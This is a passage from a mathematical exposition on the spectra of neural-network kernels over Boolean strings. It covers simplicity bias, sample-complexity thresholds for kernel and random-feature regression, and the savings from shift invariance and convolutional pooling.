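| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The totals add up to 4 because the eigenvalues of any kernel add up to the average of K(x, x), which here is (1 + 1)² = 4. The large-d approximation Φ^(k)(0)/d^k gives 1, 1/2 and 1/8, so even at d = 4 only the constant's eigenvalue is inexact.

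Because the eigenvalue at degree three is zero, the kernel's predictions never contain a product of three bits. If the target is such a product, then even after training on all 16 rows, the mean squared error over the table is at least 1, the error of predicting zero everywhere.

### What holds for every fully connected network

Yang and Salman proved an ordering of the eigenvalues that holds for any activation function, depth and weight scale. For the conjugate kernel or the NTK of a fully connected network on the Boolean cube,

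μ₀ ≥ μ₂ ≥ μ₄ ≥ … and μ₁ ≥ μ₃ ≥ μ₅ ≥ ….

They call this a weak spectral simplicity bias. The theorem does not compare even degrees with odd ones, so it is consistent with the four-bit ReLU kernels in the first section, which have a zero eigenvalue at degree three and a positive one at degree four. It also allows all the eigenvalues to be equal.

The proof starts from the Taylor coefficients of Φ, which are never negative for these networks. Multiplying out a power of x₁ + … + x_d gives only positive multiples of characters, so no eigenvalue is negative. Now take k − 2 bits with product p, and two further bits a and b. The difference μ_{k−2} − μ_k is the average of p(1 − ab)Φ(t). The factor 1 − ab is zero where a and b agree. Where they disagree, the factor is 2, and a and b cancel out of the sum in t. The difference is therefore an eigenvalue of a similar kernel on the other d − 2 bits, so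 it cannot be negative.

### Counting the functions that random networks compute

In terms of characters, the Gaussian table of an untrained, infinitely wide network is

f(x) = Σ_S √μ_|S| g_S χ_S(x),

with an independent standard Gaussian number g_S for each set S. The expected squared coefficient on a character is its eigenvalue. Yang and Salman call the share of the eigenvalue total that belongs to degree k the fractional variance of that degree. For the kernel (1 + t)² on four bits, the shares are 31%, 50% and 19% at degrees zero, one and two.

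Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) had studied the same distribution by direct sampling in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. Their network had seven input bits, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and one output, which they thresholded to get a Boolean value. Each choice of weights gives one of 2^128 possible tables of 128 zeros and ones. They sampled up to 10 billion sets of weights and counted how often each table came up.

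Some tables appeared very often, whereas if all tables were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ and none would ever appear twice. The table of rank r, counting from the most frequent, had a probability close to 1/(r ln 2^128). This formula has no adjustable parameters and gives about 1.1% for the most frequent table. Valle Pérez and colleagues infer that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but ten billion samples can show only about ten of these directly, so the rest is extrapolation. Changing the distribution of the weights made little difference.

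All the high-probability tables had low complexity. Each table was written as a string of 128 bits and scored with a complexity measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which is low when the string repeats earlier patterns. This measure stands in for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the string, which no algorithm can compute. The result is in line with a bound from algorithmic information theory of the form P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f)+b), where K(f) is the estimated complexity and a and b do not depend on f. The bound limits how probable a complex table can be, but it does not prove that a bias towards simple tables exists.

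For a network with no hidden layer, the bias towards simple functions can be calculated exactly. Mingard and Skalse (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, considered a perceptron with random weights and no bias term that takes d bits, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when their weighted sum is positive. They proved that the number of inputs it labels 1 is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to 2^d − 1. The case d = 2 shows why this favours simple functions. Both weights are negative with probability ¼, and the output is then always 0. Exactly one input is labelled 1 when one weight is positive and the sum of the two is negative. This also has probability ¼, but that probability is split equally between two functions, so the constant function is twice as likely as either of them.

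As the number of bits increases, the number of functions that output 1 on about half of their inputs grows quickly, and so does the network's preference for the constant function over any one of them. Mingard and Skalse also proved that adding ReLU layers strengthens the bias towards functions that output 1 on very few or very many inputs.

### Where the bias disappears

Yang and Salman repeated the sampling experiment with bits written as ±1 and 10,000 random networks for each setting. With ReLU, one function accounted for more than 10% of the samples. With erf, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and +1, repeats became rarer as they raised the variance of the weights, and at a variance of 4 no function appeared twice.

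The eigenvalues explain both results. For the ReLU network with weight and bias variances of 2, the constant function accounts for more than 80% of the variance, so a typical network is a constant plus small fluctuations, which thresholding usually removes. For erf without biases, the even-degree eigenvalues are zero because erf is an odd function, and most of the variance is at degree one. The seven degree-one characters share that variance, so exact repeats are less common.

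Depth can then remove the preference for low degrees. Each layer applies a fixed map to the correlation between two inputs' features. For erf with a weight variance of 4, the map pulls correlations towards zero. Two strings of seven bits that differ in one place start with a correlation of 0.71, and the formulas give 0.63 after one hidden layer and less than 0.01 after 32. Only a string and its opposite, which has every bit flipped, stay correlated, at −1. The kernel matrix is then the identity matrix minus the matrix that swaps each string with its opposite, and all its odd-degree eigenvalues are equal. Thresholding such a network gives every odd function on seven bits the same probability, 1 in 2^64.

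Simplicity bias is therefore a property of particular architectures and weight scales. Whether a function counts as simple also depends on the complexity measure. Parity of all seven bits has a one-line description, but it has the highest possible degree, so it counts as the most complex function on the cube under a kernel whose eigenvalues fall with degree. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared several complexity measures and found that they all correlated but differed in which regularities they captured.

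### Whether the bias accounts for generalisation

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested whether the bias matters for learning by adjusting its strength. They varied the standard deviation of the initial weights from 1 to 8 in networks with ten layers of width 40 and the activation function tanh, which resembles erf. For each setting, they trained the networks from 1,000 random starts on 64 of the 128 strings of seven bits until they got every training label right, then tested them on the other 64.

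Networks with a standard deviation of 1 made far fewer errors on simple targets than those with 8, but both did badly on very complex targets. A learner that picks at random among all tables that fit the training data did no better than chance. The networks with a standard deviation of 1, which were strongly biased, usually settled on a function simpler than the target, while those with 8 usually settled on a more complex one.

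The weaker bias was still large. Mingard and colleagues estimate that at a standard deviation of 8 the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. This was not enough to offset the number of complex functions, since the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. At a standard deviation of 1, the probability of each function falls roughly as 2^(−K), so all levels of complexity are about equally likely. When the probability falls more slowly, complex functions are more likely overall because there are so many more of them.

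Changing the weight scale also changes how training proceeds, so the comparison alone does not show that the initial distribution is responsible. Mingard and colleagues therefore predicted the outcome of training without simulating it. They multiplied the probability that an untrained network computes a function of a given complexity by (1 − ε)^m, the chance that a function with error rate ε fits m random training examples. They took ε from the most accurate functions at each level of complexity. The result matched the main trends in what the trained networks learned, across three targets and several sizes of training set. Larger initial weights also increased the error on image datasets, but the domain of those datasets is too large for the same calculation. Mingard and colleagues expect feature learning to matter more on large datasets.

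A preference for simple functions can also mislead a trained network. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on strings in which each bit had been flipped with probability p, while the labels came from the original strings. These flips multiply a coefficient of degree k by (1 − 2p)^k, so the best guess from a noisy string often has lower sensitivity than the true function. The transformers learned parities of a few bits and majorities of an odd number of bits, and in both cases the best guess is the true function. They usually failed to learn random functions of a few bits, although their accuracy on noisy strings was close to the best possible. LSTMs, which have less preference for low sensitivity, failed at modest noise levels even on the majorities.

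### Depth, and training every layer

For ReLU networks, depth moves the spectrum in two directions. The map from one layer to the next is the function κ₁ from the first section, and repeating it gives the kernel of a deeper network without biases. For long strings, the share of variance at degree k is the kth Taylor coefficient of the repeated map. For the conjugate kernel this gives:

| Hidden layers | Degree 0 | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 |
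|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.318 | 0.500 | 0.159 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.494 | 0.302 | 0.138 | 0.029 |
| 3 | 0.605 | 0.200 | 0.108 | 0.036 |
| 4 | 0.681 | 0.142 | 0.085 | 0.034 |

A second hidden layer brings in products of three bits, which one ReLU layer without biases cannot produce. Each extra layer also makes all inputs look more alike, which increases the constant's share at the expense of everything else. The share of degree two is largest with one hidden layer, and the share of degree three is largest with three. Yang and Salman surveyed kernels on 128 bits with up to 128 hidden layers and found that each higher degree also has a depth at which its share is largest, and that this depth increases with the degree. For erf, the pattern holds separately for odd and even degrees, and depth has a much stronger effect.

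They tested this on networks of width 1,000 with up to ten hidden layers, training only the last layer. Each target was a random combination of ten characters of the same degree, from zero to three, and each run drew up to 100 million fresh examples. The depth with the lowest validation loss increased with the degree, as the kernel theory predicted. On the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, performance also peaked at a finite depth. The best depth was one hidden layer when they trained only the last layer, and about five when they trained every layer.

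Training every layer replaces the conjugate kernel with the NTK, which puts more weight on high degrees. The extra term for the hidden weights has a factor of t in front, and this raises the degree of everything it multiplies. The four-bit ReLU kernels from the first section show the shift:

| Degree | Share in the conjugate kernel | Share in the NTK |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 23% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
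| 2 | 14% | 26% |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Yang and Salman found that, across their settings, the NTK had the larger share more often as the degree increased. In their experiments with targets of degree zero to six, training just the last layer was meaningfully better only when the target was constant.

Fractional variance predicts performance only roughly. Across the networks tested, a larger fractional variance went with a lower loss, but the relation changed with the degree and with which layers were trained. For some erf networks, the conjugate kernel had a larger fractional variance than the neural tangent kernel at a degree above zero, yet training only the last layer never did better than training all the layers. Unlike learnability, fractional variance also doesn't account for the number of training examples.

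## Polynomials of bits: how many examples and neurons are needed

Mei and colleagues proved that for long strings of d bits, if the number of training examples n is much larger than d^ℓ and much smaller than d^(ℓ+1) for some whole number ℓ, kernel ridge regression recovers the part of the target of degree at most ℓ and almost none of the rest. The test error is then close to the sum of the target's squared coefficients above degree ℓ.

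Suppose the target is the majority of three particular bits in a string of d bits. Its squared coefficients sum to ¾ at degree one and ¼ at degree three. With far fewer than d examples, the error is about 1. It drops to ¼ once the number of examples n is well above d, and stays there until n approaches d³, because the target has no part of degree two. With 1,000 bits, for example, the error is about the same for 100,000 examples as for 10 million.

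The number of random neurons, N, limits the model in the same way as the number of examples, n. If the smaller of n and N lies well between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), the model recovers degrees up to ℓ. When one is much smaller than the other, increasing the larger doesn't help.

Ghorbani and co-authors had proved the two limiting cases for inputs on a sphere in 2019, one with unlimited neurons and finitely many examples, the other with unlimited examples and finitely many neurons. Mei and colleagues used more flexible tools from random matrix theory to treat finite n and N together and to cover the cube as well as the sphere.

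### Thirty bits

A string of 30 bits has 1, 30, 435 and 4,060 characters of degrees 0 to 3. That makes 466 up to degree two and 4,526 up to degree three, so 2,000 examples should be enough for degree two but not for degree three. Similarly, 200 neurons should limit the model to degree one. The neurons can produce only a 200-dimensional space of tables, so even with every string in the training set, their squared error averaged over the 435 products of two bits is at least 54% of the products' variance.

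The theorem describes the limit of large d, where constant factors drop out, so it can be stated with d³ = 27,000 in place of 4,060. At d = 30 these factors matter, and the steps are blurred.

The kernel e^t, with t = ⟨x, y⟩/d, shows how much. It is the conjugate kernel of a two-layer network with Gaussian weights and activation function e^(z−1/2), for inputs scaled to length one. It splits into a product over bits,

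e^(⟨x,y⟩/d) = Πᵢ (cosh(1/d) + xᵢyᵢ sinh(1/d)),

so the eigenvalue at degree k is μ_k = cosh(1/d)^(d−k) sinh(1/d)^k. With 30 bits, each extra degree divides it by about 30. The formula used on the ring, with zero ridge, gives κ = 0.000096 for 2,000 examples. It also estimates how much of a character 200 neurons can represent, with N in place of n:

| Degree | Characters | Eigenvalue | Learnability with 2,000 examples, unlimited neurons | Share that 200 neurons can represent, unlimited examples |
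|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.017 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 30 | 0.0339 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 435 | 0.00113 | 0.92 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 4,060 | 0.0000376 | 0.28 | 0.01 |

With 2,000 noiseless examples, the estimated error is 0.01 for a product of two bits, 0.81 for three and 1.53 for four. The theorem's limiting values are 0, 1 and 1. The transition between learned and unlearned products sharpens slowly as the number of bits, d, grows. With 1,000 bits and 32 million examples (d^2.5), a product of two bits has learnability 0.99, but a product of three still has 0.14.

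### Gaps between eigenvalues, and a ridge that the kernel supplies

The steps come from the gaps between eigenvalues. For typical activation functions, the eigenvalue at degree k is of order 1/d^k. Eigenvalues at neighbouring degrees therefore differ by a factor of about d, and κ falls between two of them for most values of n.

To find κ, split the kernel matrix on the training inputs into a part from characters up to degree ℓ and a part from the rest. Every character squares to 1, so each diagonal entry of the high-degree part equals τ, the sum of all eigenvalues above degree ℓ. An off-diagonal entry is a sum of many terms with random signs, which mostly cancel. For e^t on 30 bits and ℓ = 2, τ is 0.194 and a typical off-diagonal entry is 0.0024. As long as n is far below the number of characters of degree ℓ + 1, the off-diagonal entries have little effect even in combination, and

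Kₙ ≈ (low-degree part) + τI.

Ridge regression adds δI to the kernel matrix, so the high-degree part acts as an extra ridge of size τ, even when δ = 0. Mei and colleagues proved that the learner then behaves like ridge regression on the whole table, multiplying the coefficient on each degree-k character by μ_k/(μ_k + κ), with κ = (δ + τ)/n. This proves the learnability formula from the ring in this setting. The factor tends to 1 for degrees up to ℓ and to 0 for higher degrees.

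Their proof of this shrinkage rule does not require gaps between eigenvalues. Without gaps, the kernel would still shrink each coefficient by its own factor, but the error would fall smoothly as n grows instead of in steps. The theorem for finitely many neurons does assume a gap. Mei and colleagues expect this assumption to matter only for targets with a large part near the cut-off.

### Why low-degree functions cannot hide on a few strings

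The argument also needs the low-degree characters to be nearly orthonormal on the training inputs, meaning that the average of χ_Sχ_T over the n examples is close to 1 when S = T and close to 0 otherwise, for all low-degree sets S and T at once. If a function is zero on nearly all strings, a random sample would usually miss the strings where it is nonzero.

Hypercontractivity rules this out. A family of functions is hypercontractive if its higher moments are at most a constant times the matching power of its mean square, with a constant that does not grow with d. On the cube, a classical inequality of Bonami and Beckner states that every polynomial f of degree ℓ satisfies

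E[f⁴] ≤ 9^ℓ (E[f²])².

A degree-two polynomial of bits with mean square 1 has a fourth moment of at most 81. For example, (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂)/2 equals 2 on a quarter of the strings and 0 elsewhere, so its mean square is 1 and its fourth moment is 4. But if a function on 30 bits is nonzero at only one string and has mean square 1, its fourth moment is 2³⁰, or about a billion.

A kernel could have such a function as its top eigenfunction, but the learner would almost always miss it, because the chance that 2,000 random strings include the one that matters is about two in a million.

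### The remaining assumptions

Most of the other conditions are about the activation function σ. Mei and colleagues apply σ to ⟨w, x⟩/√d and draw each weight vector w, like each input x, uniformly from the cube, so the weights favour no direction.

- The activation function must contain every degree up to ℓ, which means that E[σ(G)Heₖ(G)] ≠ 0 for a standard Gaussian G and each Hermite polynomial Heₖ with k ≤ ℓ. ReLU without a bias fails, because it lacks the odd degrees from three up. The shifted version max(0, z − c) passes for a generic nonzero c.
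- The activation function must not itself be a polynomial of low degree, because the extra ridge comes from the high degrees. The kernel (1 + t)² has only 466 features on 30 bits, so with zero ridge and 466 examples its matrix is nearly singular and any noise in the labels greatly increases the error.
- The eigenvalues near degree d must also be small. The product of all d bits depends only on how many of them are −1, so a function of the sum that oscillates fast enough can compute it. A network with such an activation function could learn that product before it learned products of two bits. Smooth activation functions avoid this, because each derivative they have shrinks the top eigenvalues further.
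- The activation function must not grow too fast, or a few very large feature values would dominate the kernel matrix.

The theorem's error term includes a moment of the target's high-degree part, of order slightly above 2, so the theorem guarantees little for targets with rare, enormous values. Targets with values ±1 cause no difficulty.

### More neurons than examples, and fitting noise exactly

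Once N is larger than n by a factor of a small power of d, the random-feature model has the same error as the kernel with infinitely many neurons. Each training input has a vector of N feature values. Because N is much larger than n, the high-degree parts of these vectors are nearly orthogonal for different inputs, so they add the same ridge τ as the full kernel does. The low-degree parts are accurate because N is also much larger than the number of low-degree characters. Adding more neurons does not raise the error, although counting parameters would suggest that a model with many more neurons than examples generalises badly.

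Rudi and Rosasco found in 2017 that about √n log n random features are enough, far fewer than n. Mei and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how the two analyses treat the target. Rudi and Rosasco bound the worst error over all targets with a limited kernel norm, for a fixed number of input coordinates d and up to constant factors. The newer theorem gives the error for each target separately as d grows. The two models can therefore have the same worst-case bound but different errors on a given target.

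The theorem allows δ = 0, where the model reproduces every training label, including the noise. Its prediction is a low-degree part plus a sum of terms aᵢK_high(x, xᵢ), where K_high is the kernel's part above degree ℓ. Each term is large at its own training input and tiny at almost every other string, so the model fits the noise with narrow spikes at the training inputs. As a fraction of the noise variance, the noise adds test error of order d^ℓ/n through the low-degree coefficients and n/d^(ℓ+1) through the spikes. Both contributions vanish as d grows if d^ℓ ≪ n ≪ d^(ℓ+1). At d = 30 with 2,000 examples, the added error is still 57% of the noise variance.

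No method that uses this kernel can do much better than exact fitting. Any method that minimises a training loss plus a penalty on the kernel norm returns a combination of the n functions K(·, xᵢ). Mei and colleagues proved that even the best combination, chosen with knowledge of the target's value on every input, misses almost all of the target above degree ℓ. Networks that change their features during training can do better on some targets. The proof treats each training input as a neuron, which is also why n and N play nearly interchangeable roles.

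In an experiment on a sphere with d = 50, Mei and colleagues fitted a noiseless polynomial of degree four with zero ridge and the activation function max(0, z − 0.5). The error looked the same when they exchanged n and N, and it had a large peak where the two were equal. It stayed above zero even with both n and N of order d³, as the theorem predicts for a target with a degree-four part.

### At the thresholds

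The theorem does not cover n close to a power of d, or N close to n. Misiakiewicz (2022), in *Spectrum of inner-product kernel matrices in the polynomial regime*, solved the first case for kernel regression on the cube and the sphere. When n is comparable to the number of characters of degree ℓ, the eigenvalues of the degree-ℓ part of the kernel matrix follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, the eigenvalue distribution of covariance matrices of purely random data. This part is therefore neither a small set of large eigenvalues nor a multiple of the identity.

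In this range the learner recovers all of the target below degree ℓ, some of its degree-ℓ part and none of the rest. The part above degree ℓ acts as noise, so the error can rise with more examples even when the labels are exact. The rise peaks at about d^ℓ/ℓ! examples. Its height depends on ζ = (τ + δ)/(sum of the eigenvalues at degree ℓ), where τ is the extra ridge. By the formula for the overfitting coefficient, noise of variance one adds 0.17 to the error at the peak when ζ = 1, and 4.5 when ζ = 0.01. If the target has a large degree-ℓ part, the falling error on that part can hide the peak.

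Misiakiewicz also proved that replacing the characters with independent Gaussian variables leaves the limiting test error unchanged. The same replacement fails for individual points on a ring. His error formula holds for typical targets, whose high-degree coefficients are random. For a fixed target, it depends on a property of the kernel matrix that he did not prove.

Hu, Lu and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime*, solved the remaining case for random features on the sphere, again for typical targets. Their results support the rule of thumb that, away from n = N, the error is about the larger of the error with n examples and unlimited neurons and the error with N neurons and unlimited examples. When n equals N, the n-by-N feature matrix is square and close to singular, and the error grows without bound as the ridge shrinks to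 zero. A model with as many neurons as examples can therefore do much worse than one with fewer neurons. The proof takes d to infinity before taking the ridge to zero, so it does not cover exact fitting at finite d.

### Formulas for finite n and N

Later work replaces limits with deterministic equivalents, which are formulas for the test error that depend on n, N, the ridge, the eigenvalues and the target, but not on which examples and weights were drawn. The risk formula for the ring is a deterministic equivalent for unlimited neurons. *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression* (2024) gives one for finite N, with explicit bounds on the formula's error at each n and N. This formula reproduces the known limits, both when n and N grow in proportion to d and when they grow as powers of d. *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (2024) contrasts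 such results with older ones that hold only as n and N go to infinity at a fixed ratio, and itself relies on a Gaussian approximation of the features.

These bounds depend on assumptions about how the features are distributed. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) assumes that the probability of any quadratic expression in the features deviating from its average by t units falls exponentially in t. Characters do not satisfy this uniformly in d. For example, the polynomial ((x₁ + … + x_d)²/d − 1)/√2 has degree two and mean square close to 1, but for large d the probability that its square exceeds t falls only as fast as e^(−√(t/2)). Hypercontractivity is a weaker requirement that allows this slower decay, so the theorem for the cube does not follow directly from results that assume exponential decay.

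### Inputs that are not uniform

The thresholds scale as powers of d when the inputs vary equally in every direction. In *Learning structured data with random features and kernel methods*, Misiakiewicz (2021) describes a result with Ghorbani, Mei and Montanari for uneven data, where a small number d_s of the coordinates have r times the variance of the others and the target depends only on these high-variance coordinates. The thresholds then use an effective dimension, the larger of d_s and d/r, in place of d. For example, if 30 of 1,000 coordinates have ten times the variance of the rest, the effective dimension is 100, and the threshold for degree two drops from the order of a million examples to the order of 10,000. Symmetry can also lower the thresholds. In *Generalization error of random feature and kernel methods*, Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2022) reduce both n and N by a factor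 of d by building cyclic shifts into the features.

Changing the input distribution does not always reduce the number of examples needed. *Beyond Overparameterization* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the lower bound of Ghorbani and co-authors from the sphere to Gaussian inputs. The targets are networks of L layers whose activation function raises its input to an even power k ≥ 4, so the output is a polynomial of degree k^(L−1). The paper proves that, for any fixed η > 0, the NTK needs at least order d^(k^(L−1)−η) examples to reach a small constant error on every such target. For three layers and k = 4, the degree is 16 and the requirement is close to d¹⁶.

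## Patterns that repeat under shifts: what built-in symmetry saves

Some targets on d-bit strings stay the same under any cyclic shift, where bits moved off one end return at the other. One example is x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + … + x_dx₁, which measures how often neighbouring bits agree, counting the last and first bits as neighbours. It has degree two, so an ordinary kernel needs on the order of d² examples to learn it. A kernel with the shift symmetry built in needs only about d examples.

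### One eigenfunction for each orbit

Let K be a kernel that depends only on the inner product, and let y⁽ʲ⁾ be the string y shifted by j places. The invariant kernel is the average

K_inv(x, y) = (1/d) Σⱼ K(x, y⁽ʲ⁾),

where j runs from 0 to d − 1. Its value stays the same when either string is shifted, so all its predictions are shift-invariant too.

A shift turns the product x₁x₂x₄ into x₂x₃x₅, another character of the same degree. Characters that shifts turn into one another form an orbit. The 35 characters of degree three on seven bits form five orbits of seven, represented by x₁x₂x₃, x₁x₂x₄, x₁x₂x₅, x₁x₂x₆ and x₁x₃x₅.

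The ordinary kernel is the sum of μ_k χ_S(x)χ_S(y) over all sets S, where k is the number of bits in S. Averaging over shifts replaces χ_S(y) with the mean of its orbit. Collecting the terms orbit by orbit gives

K_inv(x, y) = Σ_O μ_k ψ_O(x) ψ_O(y), with ψ_O = (1/√m) Σ_{S in O} χ_S,

where m is the number of characters in orbit O and k is their degree. Each orbit therefore keeps one eigenfunction, with the same eigenvalue as before. Every other combination of its characters, such as x₁ − x₂, now has eigenvalue zero. On seven bits, the number of eigenfunctions falls from 128 to 20.

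### Where the factor of d comes from

An orbit has fewer than d members only if a shift of less than a full turn maps a member's set of positions to itself, as with positions 1, 11 and 21 on a ring of 30. Such sets are rare, so almost all orbits have d members, and the roughly d^k/k! characters of degree k form only about d^(k−1)/k! orbits.

The extra ridge supplied by the kernel's high-degree part shrinks by the same factor. For the ordinary kernel, this ridge is τ, the high-degree part of K(x, x). The invariant kernel averages K(x, x) with the d − 1 kernel values between x and its shifted copies, whose high-degree parts are close to zero for a typical string, so the extra ridge falls to about τ/d. With no explicit ridge, the effective regularisation κ is then τ/(dn) instead of τ/n, so the invariant kernel reaches the same κ with n/d examples as the ordinary kernel does with n.

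In the earlier example with 30 bits and the kernel e^t, the invariant kernel needs 68 examples to reach the learnabilities that the ordinary kernel reached with 2,000. At zero ridge the learnabilities still add up to the number of examples, but that total is now divided among far fewer functions.

Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), in *Learning with invariances in random features and kernel models*, proved the saving in the limit of large d. When n lies well between d^(ℓ−1) and d^ℓ, the invariant kernel recovers the part of an invariant target up to degree ℓ, while the ordinary kernel recovers it only up to degree ℓ − 1. The same rule holds for the number of neurons N. An invariant random feature is the average of σ(⟨w, x⁽ʲ⁾⟩) over all shifts, which is the same as sliding one weight vector around the ring and averaging the outputs.

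The 30-bit example shows the effect on 200 neurons with unlimited examples:

| Degree | Characters | Orbits | Share that 200 ordinary neurons can represent | Share that 200 shift-averaged neurons can represent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 30 | 1 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 435 | 15 | 0.26 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 4,060 | 136 | 0.01 | 0.71 |

Mei and colleagues tested the saving with data on a sphere with d = 30, using the NTK of a five-layer ReLU network and shift-invariant targets of degree one, two and three. The invariant kernel's error dropped when n was of order 1, d and d², compared with d, d² and d³ for the ordinary kernel. They also shifted images of handwritten digits by random amounts, wrapping them round at the edges, and the invariant kernel again needed far fewer images for the same error. The saving grew as they kept more of the images' Fourier frequencies, then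 levelled off, as they expected for data with little variance at high frequencies.

### The condition on the group

The theorem also covers symmetries other than shifts around a ring. Mei and colleagues say that a group has degeneracy α if, at each fixed degree k ≥ α, the space of all degree-k polynomials has about d^α times as many dimensions as the space of invariant ones. Building in the symmetry then reduces the number of examples and neurons needed by a factor of d^α. Their proof requires α ≤ 1.

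Shifts around a ring and shifts of a two-dimensional image in both directions have α = 1. If a square image can move only sideways, α = ½ and the saving is a factor of √d. The size of the group does not determine the saving. Continuous shifts of a signal with d Fourier coefficients form an infinite group but still save only a factor of d.

The limit on α is needed to control the extra ridge. The high-degree part of K(x, x) is constant in the ordinary kernel but now varies from string to string, because for an orbit O of d characters, ψ_O² averages 1 over the cube but equals d on the string of all plus ones. Mei and colleagues prove that when α ≤ 1, strings like this are too rare to matter. On the cube, their proof also requires a polynomial activation function of high enough degree, although they expect smooth functions to work.

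The group of all reorderings of the bits is much larger than the group of shifts. Under it, all characters of the same degree form a single orbit, so an invariant kernel on 30 bits has only 31 eigenfunctions. No single α describes this group, because the saving grows with the degree.

*Invariant Kernels* (Díaz, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues, 2025) studies this case for polynomial kernels with real-valued inputs. An ordinary kernel of degree m has on the order of d^m independent features. With full permutation symmetry, the maximum is 2, 4, 7 and 12 for degrees one to four, for any d ≥ m. The same few coefficients can therefore describe a target on inputs of every length, and Díaz and colleagues fit them by least squares to examples of different lengths. Averaging directly over all 30! orderings of 30 coordinates is infeasible, so they compute the kernel from symmetric polynomials. For a fixed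 degree, this takes time proportional to d, provided the kernel's coefficients in those polynomials are known.

### Windows and pooling

The invariant kernel still needs about d^(ℓ−1) examples at degree ℓ, which is a lot for long strings. Convolutional networks reduce this further by having each neuron read only a short window of neighbouring bits. Misiakiewicz and Mei (2022), in *Learning with convolution and pooling operations in kernel methods*, worked out the tangent kernels of such networks with one hidden layer. If x₍ₖ₎ is the window of q bits starting at position k, the kernel is

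K_conv(x, y) = (1/d) Σₖ h(⟨x₍ₖ₎, y₍ₖ₎⟩/q),

where the function h depends on the activation function.

Each term can be expanded in the characters of its own window. A character χ_S appears once for every window that contains all of S, so it is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue r(S)ξ_ℓ/d, where r(S) is the number of such windows and ξ_ℓ is the eigenvalue of h at degree ℓ = |S| on strings of q bits. With windows of ten bits, the product x₁x₂x₃ fits into eight windows and x₁x₅x₁₀ into one, while x₁x₅₀ fits into none and so has eigenvalue zero.

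These eigenvalues determine the number of examples needed. Since ξ_ℓ is of order 1/q^ℓ and a typical pattern lies in about q windows, the eigenvalue is of order 1/(dq^(ℓ−1)). The kernel learns a function once n times the function's eigenvalue is much larger than the extra ridge. The ridge is of order one, so this happens when n is well above dq^(ℓ−1).

Local average pooling then averages each neuron's outputs over ω neighbouring window positions. The shifted copies of a pattern such as x₁x₂x₄ sit around a ring, and pooling treats them according to their distance from each other. The eigenfunctions are therefore combinations of these copies, weighted by a wave of frequency j around the ring. Pooling multiplies the eigenvalue by

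p_j = sin²(πjω/d) / (ω sin²(πj/d)),

which equals ω at j = 0, the shift-invariant combination. With d = 100 and ω = 10, the factor is 10 at frequency 0, 9.7 at frequency 1, 4.1 at frequency 5 and 0.49 at frequency 15. The average over all frequencies is always 1, so pooling raises the low frequencies at the expense of the high ones. Global pooling, with ω = d, keeps only frequency zero.

Misiakiewicz and Mei compare five kernels on a shift-invariant target of degree ℓ whose terms each fit into a window of q bits. The last two columns use d = 100, q = 10, ℓ = 3 and ω = 10:

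| Kernel | Examples needed | Order of magnitude | Degree-three eigenfunctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | d^ℓ | 10⁶ | 161,700 |
| Global pooling, windows of full width | d^(ℓ−1) | 10⁴ | 1,617 |
| Convolution | dq^(ℓ−1) | 10⁴ | 3,600 |
| Convolution, pooling over ω positions | dq^(ℓ−1)/ω | 10³ | 3,276 |
| Convolution and global pooling | q^(ℓ−1) | 10² | 36 |

Local pooling removes few eigenfunctions, so almost all of its saving comes from the larger eigenvalues at low frequencies. The actual numbers of examples needed may be well below these orders of magnitude, which omit constant factors such as 1/ℓ!.

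The theorems assume that q grows with d and is at most d/2. Patterns that span nearly a whole window need up to q times as many examples as the table gives, because they fit into few windows. For local pooling, Misiakiewicz and Mei prove the rate only for a simplified kernel in which the pooled segments do not overlap.

Misiakiewicz and Mei tested the five kernels on strings of 30 bits, with q = 10 and ω = 5. The target was the sum of all products of three neighbouring bits. The predicted thresholds were 100 examples for convolution with global pooling, 600 with local pooling, 900 for global pooling with full-width windows, 3,000 for convolution alone and 27,000 for the fully connected kernel. The measured errors followed the same order. For a target of degree four, the kernels did much better than predicted, which they attribute to the small window.

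Networks often follow pooling with downsampling, which keeps one of every Δ pooled outputs and so needs fewer output weights. When Δ = ω, Misiakiewicz and Mei prove that this leaves the shift-invariant part of the kernel unchanged. They conjecture that other low frequencies barely change as long as Δ ≤ ω, and their numerical checks support this. Downsampling in a one-layer kernel therefore doesn't reduce the number of examples needed, although it may help in deeper networks.

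### What the architecture cannot learn

A kernel cannot learn eigenfunctions with eigenvalue zero, however many samples it is trained on. A convolutional kernel with windows of ten bits has a mean squared error of at least 1 on the product x₁x₅₀, even after training on every string. A kernel with global pooling cannot learn x₁ alone either, because it can represent only shift-invariant functions. The closest such function is the average of all d bits, which leaves an error of 1 − 1/d, or 0.99 for 100 bits.

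The 30-bit experiment included a target of this kind. Misiakiewicz and Mei gave the products of three neighbouring bits alternating signs, so that a shift by one place reverses the sign of the sum. The fully connected kernel and plain convolution learned it as well as the version without alternating signs. Local pooling did worse, as expected, since it multiplies the eigenvalue by 0.2 for this target and by 5 for the shift-invariant one. Both globally pooled kernels had an error of 1 or more at every sample size. A mismatch between a kernel's symmetry and its target's also makes kernels fail on modular addition.

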